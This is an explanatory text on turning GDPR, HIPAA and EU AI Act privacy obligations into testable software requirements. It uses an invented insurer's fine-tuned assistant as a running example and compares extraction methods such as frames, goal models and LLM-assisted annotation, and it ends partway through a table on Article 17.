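# Turning legal privacy obligations into software requirements for AI systems

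## Privacy law, software requirements and models trained on personal data

Privacy laws govern how organisations collect, use, keep and disclose information about people. Most organisations handle that information with software, so someone has to turn the legal text into requirements that programmers can implement and testers can check. This is the work of requirements engineering, the branch of software engineering that determines what a system must do. For privacy law, the result is an obligation catalogue, an organised list of the organisation's legal obligations and the software requirements that follow from them, each linked to its legal source.

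The methods for building such catalogues were developed around databases, where each person's information is stored in records that software can find, change and delete. A machine-learning model trained on the same information has no such records, so a requirement that works for the database may not work for the model.

Requirements researchers in the United States began working on this problem in the mid-2000s with the privacy rules under HIPAA, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act, which set detailed duties for hospitals and health insurers. Travis Breaux and Annie Antón, among others, developed methods for extracting rights and obligations from those rules. Researchers then turned to the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which became law in 2016 and enforceable in May 2018. Hoofnagle, van der Sloot and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2025), in *The European Union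 general data protection regulation* (first published in 2019), trace many of the GDPR's duties to a 1995 directive that few companies obeyed because the fines were small. They also point out that the GDPR's text is vaguer than most American regulation and in places states only aspirations, which makes the engineer's job harder. From about 2023, researchers began using large language models for parts of the extraction work.

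### What the GDPR regulates and whom it binds

The GDPR (*Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2016) applies to the processing of personal data by automated means, and to paper records in structured files. Article 4 defines personal data as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person" and calls that person the data subject. Processing means almost any use or handling of data, including storing, consulting and erasing it. The law covers organisations established in the EU, wherever they process the data, and organisations elsewhere that offer goods or services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour there. It does not cover purely household activity or police work on criminal offences.

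Most disputes about the GDPR's scope concern the word "identifiable". *AI Meets the GDPR* (2025), a chapter in a handbook edited by the legal scholar Nathalie Smuha, explains that a person is identifiable if the controller or anyone else has means they are reasonably likely to use to identify that person, given the cost, time and technology available. In *Breyer*, the EU's Court of Justice applied this test to the changing IP addresses that a website records. The site's operator could not identify visitors from the addresses alone, but German law gave it a legal way to obtain the internet provider's records, for instance in criminal proceedings after a cyberattack, so the Court held that the addresses were personal data. A company that replaces names with customer numbers and keeps the key has therefore pseudonymised the data, which is a useful safeguard, but all its GDPR duties still apply.

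The law binds organisations and people, not software. It applies mainly to the controller, the party that decides why and how to process personal data. A processor handles the data on the controller's behalf and has fewer duties. A party's role depends on what it actually does, whatever the contract calls it, and can differ from one operation to the next. The chapter in Smuha's handbook illustrates this with a company that trains a model for sale and a bank that uses it to predict which borrowers will default. The company is the controller for the training data, and the bank is the controller for its customers' data when it runs the model. If the company computes the scores for the bank on its own machines, it can be the bank's processor for that operation. Under Article 28, a processor that starts to set its own purposes becomes a controller for that processing, as when a supplier reuses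 a client's data to improve its own product.

Three groups of provisions matter most for someone building a catalogue. The first is the principles in Article 5. Processing must be lawful, fair and transparent. Controllers must collect data for specified purposes, hold no more than those purposes need, keep it accurate and secure, and stop keeping it in identifiable form once those purposes no longer need it. The article's second paragraph adds accountability, which means that controllers must be able to demonstrate that they comply with these principles. Article 5 doesn't specify retention periods or permitted data fields, so nobody can test a system against it directly.

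The individual rights in Articles 12 to 22 are closer to something one can program, because most of them start with a request and end with a response. Articles 13 to 22 cover the notices that people must receive, access to one's data, correction, erasure, restriction of use, transfer to another provider, objection, and protection against certain fully automated decisions. Under Article 12, the controller must report what it has done about a request without undue delay and within one month at most. It may take two more months where the complexity and number of requests make that necessary, but it must announce the extension and give its reasons within the first month. If it refuses to act, it must explain why within the same month and tell the person how to complain.

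The remaining group of duties concerns design and proof, and the main ones are in Articles 24, 25, 30 and 35. Article 24 requires measures that ensure compliance and allow the controller to demonstrate it. Article 25, known as data protection by design and by default, requires the controller to build in safeguards from the moment it chooses the means of processing, and to process by default only the data necessary for each purpose. Article 30 requires a written record of processing activities, including their purposes, the categories of data and recipients, and, where possible, the planned time limits for erasure. Article 35 requires an impact assessment before any processing likely to create a high risk for individuals. A catalogue that covers only the rights of individuals will miss these duties, because they do not depend on a customer request.

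A proposal called the Digital Omnibus would revise parts of the GDPR. The member states' governments agreed their negotiating position in October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). According to White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, that position keeps the current definition of personal data and clarifies the use of such data to train AI. The European Parliament had not yet settled its position. The articles described here are the text adopted in 2016.

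### From a legal provision to evidence

A software requirement is a testable statement of what a system must do or how well it must do it. Functional requirements describe what the system does, such as "the system shall export a customer's data as a file". Non-functional requirements cover qualities such as speed, security and reliability, as in "the export shall finish within ten minutes". *A Rapid Review Regarding the Concept of Legal Requirements in Requirements Engineering* (Ruohonen, 2025) examined 21 papers and found the concept poorly defined, with some authors treating legal requirements as functional and others as non-functional. The disagreement matters little in practice if engineers classify each requirement rather than the law it comes from. For example, the one-month limit in Article 12 can lead to both a function that finds a customer's records and a limit on how long the search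 may take.

Turning a law into a software requirement takes several steps. Abualhaija, Ceci and Briand (2023), in *Legal Requirements Analysis*, distinguish a provision, which is the wording of the law, from a norm, which is the rule a reader interprets that wording to express. Engineers work mainly with norms that are obligations, which state what a named party must or must not do, with any conditions and exceptions. A right must first be restated as an obligation, so the customer's right of access becomes the controller's obligation to provide access. The engineer then derives a requirement from the obligation and an acceptance test from the requirement. The test and the running system produce evidence that the controller can show to a regulator. Recorded connections between these items, called trace links, let a reader trace any line of a test report back to the article behind it, or an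 amended article forward to the code it affects.

The table shows this chain for Article 33, on personal data breaches. The requirement and the test are examples that cover only part of the obligation.

| Step | Example |
|---|---|
| Provision | Article 33(1): notify the authority, where feasible, "not later than 72 hours after having become aware of it" |
| Obligation | The controller must notify the competent supervisory authority of a breach without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk |
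| Requirement | When staff record that they have become aware of a breach, the incident system shall show the privacy team a deadline 72 hours after the time of awareness |
| Acceptance test | Enter a breach that began on Friday at 09:00 and came to light on Monday at 09:00. The system must show Thursday at 09:00 |
| Evidence | The dated test result and, for a real breach, the incident record and the notification sent to the authority |

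Each step can lose part of the law's meaning. Abualhaija and colleagues use the same article as their running example, and one of their sample requirements has the software email the company's chief information officer within 72 hours of the breach's occurrence. Article 33 instead counts the 72 hours from when the controller becomes aware of the breach, and it requires notice to the supervisory authority. Under the sample wording, the breach in the table would already be at its deadline when staff discovered it. The email may be a sensible internal step, and they offer it only as an illustration, but a catalogue that recorded it as the whole of Article 33 would be wrong. Because a system could pass every test of that requirement without notifying the authority, someone has to compare the requirement with the provision to find the error.

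Some obligations never become software requirements. Under Article 35, a controller that has a data protection officer must seek the officer's advice during an impact assessment. A system can store the advice or remind somebody to ask for it, but the duty remains with the controller. A good catalogue still includes such obligations, each assigned to a person.

### How a model learns from data

A language model is, in effect, a very large formula. Its input is text cut into short pieces called tokens, and its output is a probability for each token that could come next. The software picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the formula again, repeating this until the answer is complete. Training sets the adjustable numbers in the formula, called weights, of which there are often billions.

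During training the software gives the model a passage and checks what probability *p* the model assigned to the token that really came next. It then computes an error, called the loss, usually −log *p*, which is zero when *p* is 1 and grows as *p* falls. Finally it shifts the weights a little in the direction that reduces the loss:

new weights = old weights − learning rate × gradient of the loss

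The gradient measures how strongly the loss would respond to a change in each weight, and the learning rate is a small number that limits the size of each update. The software repeats the update over the whole training set, one batch of examples at a time. Fine-tuning uses the same procedure but starts with weights from earlier training and a smaller, specialised set of examples. Organisations fine-tune because it costs far less than training a model from scratch.

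The update rule makes a model very different from a database. One conversation in the training set can change many weights, and each weight reflects the combined effect of many conversations. Each training step also starts from the weights the previous step produced, so a conversation's effect depends on all the examples before it. The finished model therefore has no separate record for each person, and developers cannot simply subtract one person's contribution after training.

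### An invented example: the insurer's assistant

In this invented case, an insurer in the EU wants an assistant that answers customers' questions in writing. It obtains the weights of a general language model from a developer and fine-tunes them on 200,000 past support conversations from 50,000 customers. A cloud company runs the computers on the insurer's instructions. One of these customers wrote to the insurer four times about a burst pipe and has since cancelled the policy. Once the assistant is in service, this customer asks the insurer to erase all personal data about them.

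The insurer chose the purpose and data for the fine-tuning, so it is the controller for the fine-tuning and for the assistant's daily use. The cloud company is its processor. The developer decided how to train the original model and is responsible for any personal data used in that training. The customer's request to the insurer concerns the insurer's own processing, and the data may be in six places.

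| Place | What it holds | Can the insurer find this customer's data there? |
|---|---|---|
| Training set | The 200,000 conversations | Yes, if each still carries a customer number |
| Prompts | The text sent to the model for each answer: the question, instructions and any passages from the customer's file | Yes, while the software holds them |
| Logs | Stored copies of prompts and answers | Usually, though other customers' messages may also mention this person |
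| Retrieval store | Policy documents and claims notes that the software searches when a question arrives, copying relevant passages into the prompt | Yes, by customer number |
| Weights | The numbers that fine-tuning produced | No, there is no record to look up |
| Inferences | Conclusions about a person that the system draws, such as "likely to cancel" | Yes, if the system stores them under the customer's number |

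Inferences are easy to overlook, because the customer never supplied them. They are still information relating to an identifiable person, and a wrong one can do as much harm as a wrong address. (Engineers also use "inference" for the act of running a trained model.)

Suppose the request arrives on 3 March. By 3 April, the insurer must tell the customer either what it has done or that it needs longer, which extends the deadline to 3 June at the latest. For the conversations, logs, claims notes and stored inferences, its engineers can write a familiar requirement: after an approved request, the system shall delete every record that carries the customer's number, except those the law allows or requires the insurer to keep. The acceptance test is a search for that number, which should return only those exceptions.

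The insurer cannot run the same search on the model's weights. Deleting the four conversations from the training set does not change the fine-tuned model, so the assistant will keep answering other customers with weights that those conversations helped to set. Any further duty the insurer has to the customer depends first on whether the weights contain the customer's personal data, since a model may memorise parts of some conversations and retain nothing recoverable from others.

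## Choosing the legal sources and keeping up with changes in the law

Before the insurer's engineers can list its obligations, someone must decide which texts to take them from. The GDPR alone is not enough. Article 20, for example, entitles customers to receive the data they have "provided" to a company in a "structured, commonly used and machine-readable format". It does not specify a format or make clear whether customers have "provided" the data that a phone app records about their driving. Court judgments, regulators' guidelines and academic commentary answer some of these questions, but they do not all bind the insurer. The catalogue therefore has to record each requirement's source and how much legal force that source has.

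### What each kind of source supplies

Abualhaija, Ceci and colleagues (2025) drew on most of these sources in *LLM-assisted Extraction of Regulatory Requirements* when they compiled requirements for the GDPR rights to access one's data and to take it to another provider (portability). All the examples in the table except the technical standard come from their work.

| Source | Legal force | Level of detail | Example |
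|---|---|---|---|
| Statutes and regulations | Binding | Mostly general | People can ask whether a company processes data about them |
| Court judgments | Binding on the point decided, if the court has authority over the matter | Precise on the dispute, little beyond it | The company must supply extracts or whole documents where the data would make no sense without them |
| Regulators' guidelines | Advisory | Often detailed, with examples | People should be able to request access inside the company's own app, or failing that through an online link |
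| Technical standards | Voluntary, unless a law or contract makes them compulsory | Very detailed on security and management, thin on individual rights | ISO/IEC 27701, on managing privacy within an organisation |
| Scholarship and expert opinion | None | Varies | A definition of the data a person has "provided" |

Guidelines supply much of the everyday detail. In the EU, the most important ones come from the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators. In *Brussels Tries to Fix the GDPR Without Making It Worse*, Barczentewicz (2026) harshly criticises the board but accepts that it has considerable influence over governments, even though it does not make law. A company may depart from a guideline, but it may then have to defend its choice before a regulator that helped write the guideline. In the United States, detailed rules from a government department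 can be binding. The HIPAA rules, for example, bind hospitals as a statute would. An engineer should therefore check a document's legal status as well as its publisher.

Technical standards can also gain legal weight. Under Article 24 of the GDPR, a company can use an approved certification to help demonstrate compliance, but certification alone does not prove it. The EU AI Act, which regulates AI systems according to their risk, gives some standards a stronger effect. A high-risk system that conforms to a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers, provided the EU has published the standard's reference in its Official Journal.

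Recitals, the numbered explanatory paragraphs at the start of an EU law, need separate treatment because they are printed in the same document as the binding articles. The GDPR has 173 of them. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) explains that recitals can influence how people interpret a law but lack the force of its operative text. For example, Recital 26 contains the test for whether someone is identifiable, which helps to interpret Article 4. Recital 68 encourages companies to develop interoperable formats for data portability, but no GDPR article obliges them to. An entry that reads "the system shall use an interoperable format" and cites only Recital 68 is therefore a recommendation. When Abualhaija and colleagues had a language model draft requirements, it often cited recitals alone, which left the references incomplete.

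### An expert-built list of 108 requirements

The same researchers first built their list by hand, using a procedure that is a useful model for anyone starting a catalogue. Six of them took part, with backgrounds in requirements engineering, legal informatics and law. They first chose their sources and gave each type a code, so that every requirement would carry a trace link. One lawyer then extracted the requirements for access. Two other experts each extracted the requirements for portability independently, then combined their results. The group discussed and revised both sets in four meetings of up to two hours each, and three members rewrote the requirements in a uniform template.

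The finished list has 108 requirements, 61 for access and 47 for portability. The GDPR itself supplied only 33 of the access requirements and 18 of the portability requirements, and other sources supplied the remaining 57, just over half. Reading only the GDPR article on a particular right would also miss requirements. Article 15, on access, supplied only 18 of the 61 access requirements, and other GDPR provisions, such as Article 12, supplied another 15.

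Two of the portability requirements show how the extra sources change what engineers build. PRT01 follows the wording of the GDPR and requires the system to transfer to users, on request, all data they provided. PRT02 draws on regulators' guidelines and an academic article. It requires the transfer to include all personal data collected with consent or under a contract, with examples such as location data, fitness data and purchase history. Suppose the insurer also sells car insurance priced by an app that records how customers drive. An engineer working from PRT01 might export only the application form, while PRT02 would lead them to include the driving data as well.

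Abualhaija and colleagues also gave each requirement one of two compliance levels, depending mainly on its source. Requirements from legislation and court judgments are the minimum, and failing one counts as a breach. Requirements from guidelines, scholarship and expert opinion are best practices, and failing one raises a warning, because the company would find it harder to argue that it complies. For example, a warning suits PRT18, which calls for a tool that lets users choose which data to receive and leave out data about other people, because the guidelines describe such tools as a leading practice.

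The scoring is less reliable when a guideline interprets a binding article. PRT02 would produce only a warning because it came from guidelines and scholarship, yet it explains what "provided" means in Article 20. If a court adopts the same reading, an export without the driving data breaches that article. The scoring can also report a failure where there is no breach. The list's first access requirement is that the system shall let people ask whether it processes data about them. A company whose software lacks this function fails the requirement, even if its staff comply with the law by answering every such request correctly and on time. A catalogue can avoid both errors by recording the legal force of the obligation separately from the authority behind the chosen interpretation.

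The count of 108 requirements depends on how the team divided the legal duties, and another team could divide the same duties into 80 or 150. The researchers did not calculate how often their experts agreed, and a single lawyer produced the first draft of the access list. Where their sources offered competing definitions of "provided" data, they chose the one from the official guidelines and kept a trace link to the alternative, so anyone who later disputes the choice can see what the experts rejected.

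### Which entries apply to a given organisation

A general list still contains duties that a particular organisation does not have. Its role, its territory and its sector determine which entries apply.

A company's role can differ from one use of data to another, so engineers should apply this filter to each use, not once for the whole company. In the insurer's case, Article 33 requires the cloud company, as processor, to tell the insurer about a breach without undue delay, and the insurer has the 72-hour deadline for telling the regulator. The AI Act instead divides responsibility between the provider, which develops a system or has it developed and supplies it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it. An insurer that builds its own assistant may be both, so the catalogue needs a separate role field for each law.

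Privacy obligations vary by territory, even within the EU, because the GDPR leaves some choices to member states. Under Article 8, an online service can rely on a child's own consent from the age of 16, but a member state may lower this age to as little as 13. The requirement for a sign-up page must therefore set this age by country. California's Consumer Privacy Act protects residents of that state and applies only to businesses above certain thresholds, such as annual revenue or the number of people whose data they handle.

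American privacy law also depends heavily on sector. HIPAA binds health insurers, most healthcare providers, the clearing houses that process their claims, and contractors that handle patient data for them. It doesn't cover a home insurer that writes "customer slipped on wet floor, broke wrist" in a claims note. Under the GDPR, that note contains health data, which Article 9 gives special protection no matter what kind of company holds it.

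Filtering mistakes are hard to detect because no test fails when a requirement is missing. The team should keep excluded entries in the catalogue with the reason for each exclusion, so that a reviewer can challenge it and the team can restore the entry if the business changes.

### Merging duties from several laws

Once two or more laws apply, their duties overlap. The simplest way to combine them is to follow the strictest rule everywhere. Take a commercial hospital group with patients in Germany and California. The GDPR gives it one month to respond to a request for access, and HIPAA gives it 30 days. (California's privacy act allows 45 days but exempts medical records that HIPAA covers, so it would apply to data such as newsletter sign-ups.) Which limit is stricter depends on the date:

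| Request received | GDPR: one month | HIPAA: 30 days | Earlier deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 January 2027 | 28 February | 2 March | GDPR |
| 1 July 2027 | 1 August | 31 July | HIPAA |

A merged requirement of "within one month" would exceed HIPAA's limit in July. The system should calculate both deadlines and use the earlier one.

This approach works when the laws differ only in degree, but it is harder to apply when a duty has several parts. The GDPR sets the shorter deadline for reporting a breach to the regulator, but it requires notice to the affected people only when the breach is likely to put them at high risk. HIPAA allows up to 60 days but generally requires hospitals to notify patients unless there is a low probability that the data was compromised. The group therefore has to compare the recipient, the threshold and the deadline separately. Treating the GDPR as the stricter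 law for the whole duty would leave some American patients without the notice HIPAA requires.

Sometimes no rule is the strictest, because the laws require opposite things. HIPAA requires a hospital to keep a patient's signed authorisation for disclosing records for six years, but the GDPR may require erasure sooner. The GDPR exempts records that a company must keep by law, but only if that law is EU or member state law. If HIPAA and the GDPR both cover the same form, the hospital may have to break one to comply with the other. Lawyers must then decide whether both laws apply, or whether another exception does, such as the one for legal claims.

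A second method, which suits the right to deletion, is to write one requirement with a variant for each law. The California act covers information that a business collected from the consumer, while the GDPR's right to erasure covers any personal data about the person, including a stored inference such as "likely to cancel". One deletion function can serve both laws if it selects records according to the law that applies.

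Variants fail when the system picks the wrong law. The GDPR protects everyone whose data an EU company processes in the course of its EU business, wherever they live. If the system sorted customers by postal address, a Californian customer of the EU insurer would lose that protection. Variants also require a lot of testing. If each of four laws may or may not apply to a customer, there are 2⁴, or 16, combinations to check.

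The third option, separate catalogues, works well for subsidiaries with their own staff and software but fails when they share a component. Suppose one team configures a common logging service to delete everything after 30 days, as its privacy catalogue requires, and another team uses the same service for a high-risk AI system. The AI Act requires the deployer of that system to keep its automatic logs for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. Each catalogue looks correct on its own, so the teams would find the conflict only by comparing them. Shared components therefore need a common list of requirements, even if the catalogues otherwise remain separate.

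### Recording versions: the Digital Omnibus

Laws also change after the catalogue is finished. Each entry should state which version of the source it uses, when that version begins to apply and what replaces it. The adoption date is not enough, since enforcement of the GDPR, for example, began two years after its adoption. Deadlines can also change. According to Barczentewicz, an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed several in the AI Act. Old versions must remain available because a regulator investigating events from 2025 will usually apply the rules in force then.

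The European Commission's pending *Digital Omnibus*, published on 19 November 2025, shows how one change in the law can affect many requirements in a catalogue. It would alter the definition of personal data in Article 4 of the GDPR. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, links this change to a September 2025 judgment in which the Court of Justice held that pseudonymised data can be personal data in certain circumstances. Under the Commission's wording, information would not be personal data for one organisation merely because another could identify the person.

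Suppose the insurer replaces the customer numbers in its support conversations with codes, removes names and addresses, and gives the result to a university laboratory for the laboratory's own research. The insurer keeps the key, so the GDPR still applies to its own copy. It is less certain whether the GDPR applies to the laboratory's copy. Under the Commission's wording, it would not apply if the laboratory has no realistic means of identifying anyone.

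Commentators disagree about how much the amendment would change. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, opposes it because it affects whether the GDPR applies at all. Barczentewicz supports it but thinks its practical importance is easy to overstate, because under the European Data Protection Board's recent guidelines on anonymisation, whether data is personal already depends on who holds it. A catalogue that records each party's ability to identify people would need little revision, but one that treats all pseudonymised data as personal for everyone would need every entry for recipients like the laboratory to be reconsidered. The board's guidelines are a reason to reconsider those entries even if Article 4 stays the same.

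The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, would keep the existing definition. White reports that its position of 21 October 2026 also includes standards for pseudonymisation. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, adds that the board would give technical and legal advice on applying them. The Commission had instead wanted the power to set criteria in binding implementing acts. The scoring described above could therefore class the same technical rule as a minimum under the Commission's plan and a best practice under the Council's.

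The two institutions are closer on AI training. Both would confirm that a company can rely on its "legitimate interests", an existing legal basis in Article 6 that does not require consent. The Commission put this in a new Article 88c. Digital Watch's *Proposed GDPR changes target AI development* lists the conditions: the processing must be necessary, and the company must weigh its interests against those of the people concerned, who must have an unconditional right to object. The Commission also proposed an exception for sensitive data, such as health information, that remains in a training set. According to Taylor Wessing, a law firm, companies would have to try to avoid collecting such data and remove any they find, unless removal would take disproportionate effort.

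An earlier Council draft had moved much of Article 88c into a recital, which would have reduced its legal force. The October text restores it as an article, numbered 88bis. Accounts of its effect differ. noyb, a privacy campaign group that opposes the change, argues in *AI* (2026) that companies' interests would automatically prevail and that the text mentions only safeguards already in the GDPR, including the ordinary right to object in Article 21. Rudl says legitimate interest under Article 6 remains the legal basis, with a right to object, and White reports that the Council wants to maintain appropriate safeguards. If the right to object is unconditional, engineers can design the system to accept every objection automatically. Under Article 21, people must give reasons relating to their situation, and the company can refuse if it demonstrates compelling grounds, so someone has to review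 each case.

The table shows which of the insurer's and the laboratory's entries each version would reopen. It includes breach notification because the Commission would extend the deadline from 72 to 96 hours and would require companies to report only breaches that pose a high risk, as the law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes.

| Catalogue entry | If the Commission's text becomes law | If the Council's text becomes law |
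|---|---|---|
| Whether the laboratory holds personal data | Reopen under the new definition | Keep the definition, but check the new pseudonymisation rules |
| Legal basis for fine-tuning | Reopen: cite Article 88c and record the balancing of interests | Reopen: cite Article 88bis and check what balancing it still requires |
| Objections to training | Reopen: accept every objection | Keep the case-by-case review, if noyb reads the text correctly |
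| Sensitive data in the training set | Reopen: add duties to avoid and remove it, with the effort exception | Reopen: apply the Council's own safeguards |
| Breach notification | Reopen the threshold, the deadline and the recipient, which becomes a single EU portal | Reopen the recipient, which becomes a national portal, and check the final threshold and deadline |

The insurer should mark these entries as pending and keep its working requirements unchanged until a new text applies. The European Parliament's two lead committees published a draft report in June 2026 that left the definition and the AI provisions for later, and members then filed more than 1,000 amendments. *EU digital reform shouldn't amend personal data definition, says key lawmaker* (Tar, 2026) reports that Marina Kaljurand, one of the two lead negotiators, opposes changing the definition. Parliament expects to settle its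 position in February 2027 and will then negotiate the final wording with the Council and the Commission. That wording may differ from both columns of the table.

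## Breaking a legal article into separate obligations

Once the team has chosen its sources, it has to turn each relevant provision into catalogue entries, and one article usually needs several. Article 17 of the GDPR, on the right to erasure, contains a right, two duties, six grounds and five exceptions, and Articles 12 and 19 add a deadline and more duties. The team couldn't test a single entry covering all of this, because a company can comply with one part and breach another.

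### The parts of an obligation

Analysts look for much the same parts in every provision, whatever method they use. Article 19 contains all of them. It requires a controller that has corrected, erased or restricted someone's data to tell everyone it disclosed the data to.

| Part | Question | Answer in Article 19 |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | Who has to act? | The controller |
| Modality | Must they, may they, or must they not? | "Shall", so they must |
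| Action | What must they do? | Communicate |
| Object | What does the action concern? | The correction, erasure or restriction |
| Beneficiary | Whom does it protect? | The data subject, although the message goes to the recipients |
| Conditions | When does the duty apply? | The controller has made the change and had disclosed the data |
| Exceptions | When does it not apply? | Telling the recipients is impossible or takes disproportionate effort |
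| Cross-references | What else must one read? | Articles 16, 17(1) and 18 |

Article 19 also requires the controller to tell the data subject, on request, who the recipients are. This duty has its own action and condition, so it needs its own entry. Abualhaija and colleagues split Article 33(1) in the same way, into a duty to report a breach within 72 hours and a duty to give reasons if the report is late. American regulations often put the words that several obligations share in an opening line. One HIPAA paragraph begins "A group health plan must" and continues in two sub-paragraphs, one on maintaining a privacy notice and one on providing it to people who ask. The analyst writes these as two obligations and names the group health plan as the actor in each.

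Sometimes the text names no actor. *Lost in EU Regulation?* (Dal Pont, Galli and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from Article 14 of the AI Act, under which human oversight measures "shall be commensurate with the risks". The subject of that clause is the measures, not a company, so the analyst has to work out from the surrounding provisions which company must make them adequate. A law's definitions do not always list every actor either. *Legal Requirements Acquisition for the Specification of Legally Compliant Information Systems* (Breaux, 2009) studied HIPAA's rules on access to health information and found that the definitions covered only 45% of the parties that the rules mention.

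The word "shall" does not reliably indicate an obligation or prohibition. Dal Pont and colleagues searched the GDPR for words such as "shall" and "must" and had a language model classify the 423 sentences they found. The model labelled 352 as obligations or prohibitions. Most of the others created a legal status or granted a right. The phrase "is not required to" is also easy to misread, because it removes a duty without forbidding the action.

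Conditions seem to be the hardest part to extract. When the same model broke GDPR obligations into their parts, legal experts accepted its output for the required action in 87% of cases, but for the conditions in only 45%. The sample was only about 30 sentences. A missing condition is a serious error in any catalogue because it makes a limited duty look as if it always applies.

### Deriving a duty from a right

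Many privacy provisions describe what a person can claim without stating what the company must do. Article 16, for example, gives people the right to have the controller correct inaccurate data about them. Analysts can derive the missing duty using the work of the American legal scholar Wesley Hohfeld. In articles from 1913 and 1917, Hohfeld argued that lawyers used the word "right" for several different legal positions, and that each has a counterpart held by someone else.

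A right in Hohfeld's strict sense is a claim against another party. If a customer has a right that the insurer correct an address, the insurer has a duty to that customer to correct it. Restating the right as a duty adds nothing to the law because both describe the same legal relation. The analyst names the controller as the actor and the data subject as the beneficiary, states what the data subject is entitled to as the action, and keeps the conditions. Article 16 then becomes "The controller must correct inaccurate personal data about the data subject without undue delay."

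The conversion does not work for every sentence that gives someone a choice. HIPAA allows a hospital to disclose patient information to the police in certain situations. Hohfeld called this freedom a privilege. Its only counterpart is the patient's lack of a claim to stop the disclosure, and the hospital has no duty to make it. An analyst who paired every "may" with a duty would invent obligations. Breaux's thesis could lead analysts to make this mistake because it equates permissions with Hohfeld's rights, although most permissions to act are privileges in Hohfeld's scheme.

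Some rights are what Hohfeld called powers, which let one person change another's legal position. For example, when a customer withdraws consent, the insurer loses its permission to rely on that consent and may then have a duty to erase the customer's data. Software has to record the withdrawal as a dated event because other duties depend on it.

Automated extraction can lose duties if it ignores these pairs. Dal Pont and colleagues' software passed only obligations and prohibitions to its next stage. It set aside 23 GDPR sentences that the model had classified as granting a right or a power, along with any duties those sentences implied.

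Analysts can also infer a right from a duty. For example, a group health plan must provide a privacy notice on request. Breaux's software swaps the two parties and replaces "provide" with "receive" to infer that any person may receive the notice. The inferred right helps engineers see that people need a way to request the notice.

### What the main extraction methods make visible

#### Frames

Breaux and Antón developed one of the most detailed manual methods. The analyst marks phrases in the legal text with codes for parts such as the actor, action, object and conditions. Software then puts each phrase into a table called a frame, which has one slot for each part and a link to the original line. An empty slot shows the analyst that the text may have left something out.

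*Managing Ambiguity and Traceability in Regulatory Requirements* (Breaux and Antón, 2007) reports results for four sections of the HIPAA Privacy Rule, which cover privacy notices and patients' requests to restrict, see or amend their records. Breaux extracted 146 statements: 100 obligations, 34 permissions, 7 facts, 3 prohibitions and 2 statements that a duty does not apply. An earlier manual analysis of the same sections had found 54 fewer obligations. Many of the obligations it missed specify what notices and letters of refusal must contain.

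These counts depend on the method as well as the law. Breaux's 2009 thesis lists only 74 obligations for the same four sections. The mix of permissions, prohibitions and obligations also varies between parts of a law. In the thesis, the rules on access to health information consist of 251 permissions, 49 prohibitions and no obligations. Engineers would build those rules mainly as access controls, which decide whether a person may see a record for a given purpose. The controls would also need to check many facts first, because the 300 rules have 554 conditions.

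Breaux and Antón's most useful result for catalogue builders is that a single network of dependencies connected 122 of the 146 statements, so an engineer who read a HIPAA paragraph on its own would usually miss something that affects it. They derived 168 dependencies from about 90 cross-references. In 150 of them, one statement added detail to another, and in 18, one was an exception to another.

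#### Goal models

Frames show what each sentence requires, but not whether a duty conflicts with the company's aims. Goal models, diagrams that connect each party's aims to the tasks that would achieve them, are better suited to that. Nomos, a modelling method that builds on Hohfeld's categories, adds legal rights and duties to such a diagram. Legal GRL does something similar by extending the Goal-oriented Requirement Language, an existing notation. In the insurer's case, a goal model could show that deleting old claims files serves the duty to erase but undermines the aim of keeping evidence for lawsuits. The team could then look for a task that serves both, such as moving the evidence to a restricted archive.

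The diagrams take effort to build and read. Nair and Anish (2026) note in *From Regulation to Requirements* that both methods are closely tied to their own notations, which makes them harder to automate and less accessible to outsiders.

#### Semi-automatic annotation

Zeni and colleagues built GaiusT to reduce the manual work. The tool uses grammatical patterns to mark rights, obligations, actors and constraints in a legal text, and an analyst then checks the result. According to Dal Pont and colleagues, such tools often have trouble connecting a constraint to the right party in complex regulations. Nair and Anish add that GaiusT needed considerable reconfiguration for each new body of law.

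Sleimi and colleagues used a parser, software that works out the grammatical structure of a sentence, and wrote rules to label its parts. Abualhaija and colleagues describe rules of this kind, such as one that labels the phrase containing the subject of the main verb as the actor, and another that labels a phrase starting with "if" or "in case of" as a condition. Such rules are easy to inspect and work well on "the controller shall notify the authority". In Article 16, however, the subject of the main verb, "have", is the data subject, so the first rule would label the data subject as the actor. Someone still has to apply Hohfeld's pairing to find the controller's duty.

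#### Machine-readable logic

The most formal methods translate each obligation into logic, so that software can determine which duties apply to a given set of facts. LegalRuleML is an XML format for exchanging legal rules in logical form. The DAPRECO knowledge base, which Livio Robaldo and colleagues published in 2020, uses it to encode GDPR provisions as if-then rules. Some of these rules state obligations or permissions, and others define concepts such as valid consent.

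Exceptions can create contradictions in ordinary logic. Under HIPAA, a hospital that has agreed to restrict a patient's information must not disclose it, but may disclose it for emergency treatment. In an emergency, two plain if-then rules would both forbid and allow the same disclosure. Defeasible logic avoids this by treating a rule's conclusion as provisional. The prohibition holds unless a rule with higher priority defeats it, and the analyst gives the emergency rule higher priority. If the legislature later adds another exception, the analyst can add a rule without rewriting the prohibition.

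A formal rule can still misstate the law. Abualhaija and colleagues offer a formula for Article 33 in which a controller complies if it either reports a breach within 72 hours or gives reasons for the delay. A company that could easily have reported on the first day but waited until the fifth would satisfy this formula by giving reasons, but it would still violate Article 33, because reasons do not excuse a delay it could have avoided. Abualhaija and colleagues also split the article into two separate duties, which avoids this error.

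### Article 17 as seven obligations

Nair and Anish introduce their work by quoting the beginning of Article 17's first paragraph and suggesting a requirement that the system delete a person's data after an approved erasure request. This example is only an illustration, but most of the legal work is deciding which requests to approve. The full text of the article, read with Articles 12 and 19, gives the controller seven obligations.

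| | Source | When it applies | What the controller must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Art. 17(1) | At least one of six grounds applies | Erase the data without undue delay |
| 2 | Art. 17(2) | It has made the data public and must erase them | Take reasonable steps to tell other controllers using the data that the person wants links and copies erased |
| 3 | Art. 12(3) | It receives a request | Report what it has done within one month, or within the extended period |
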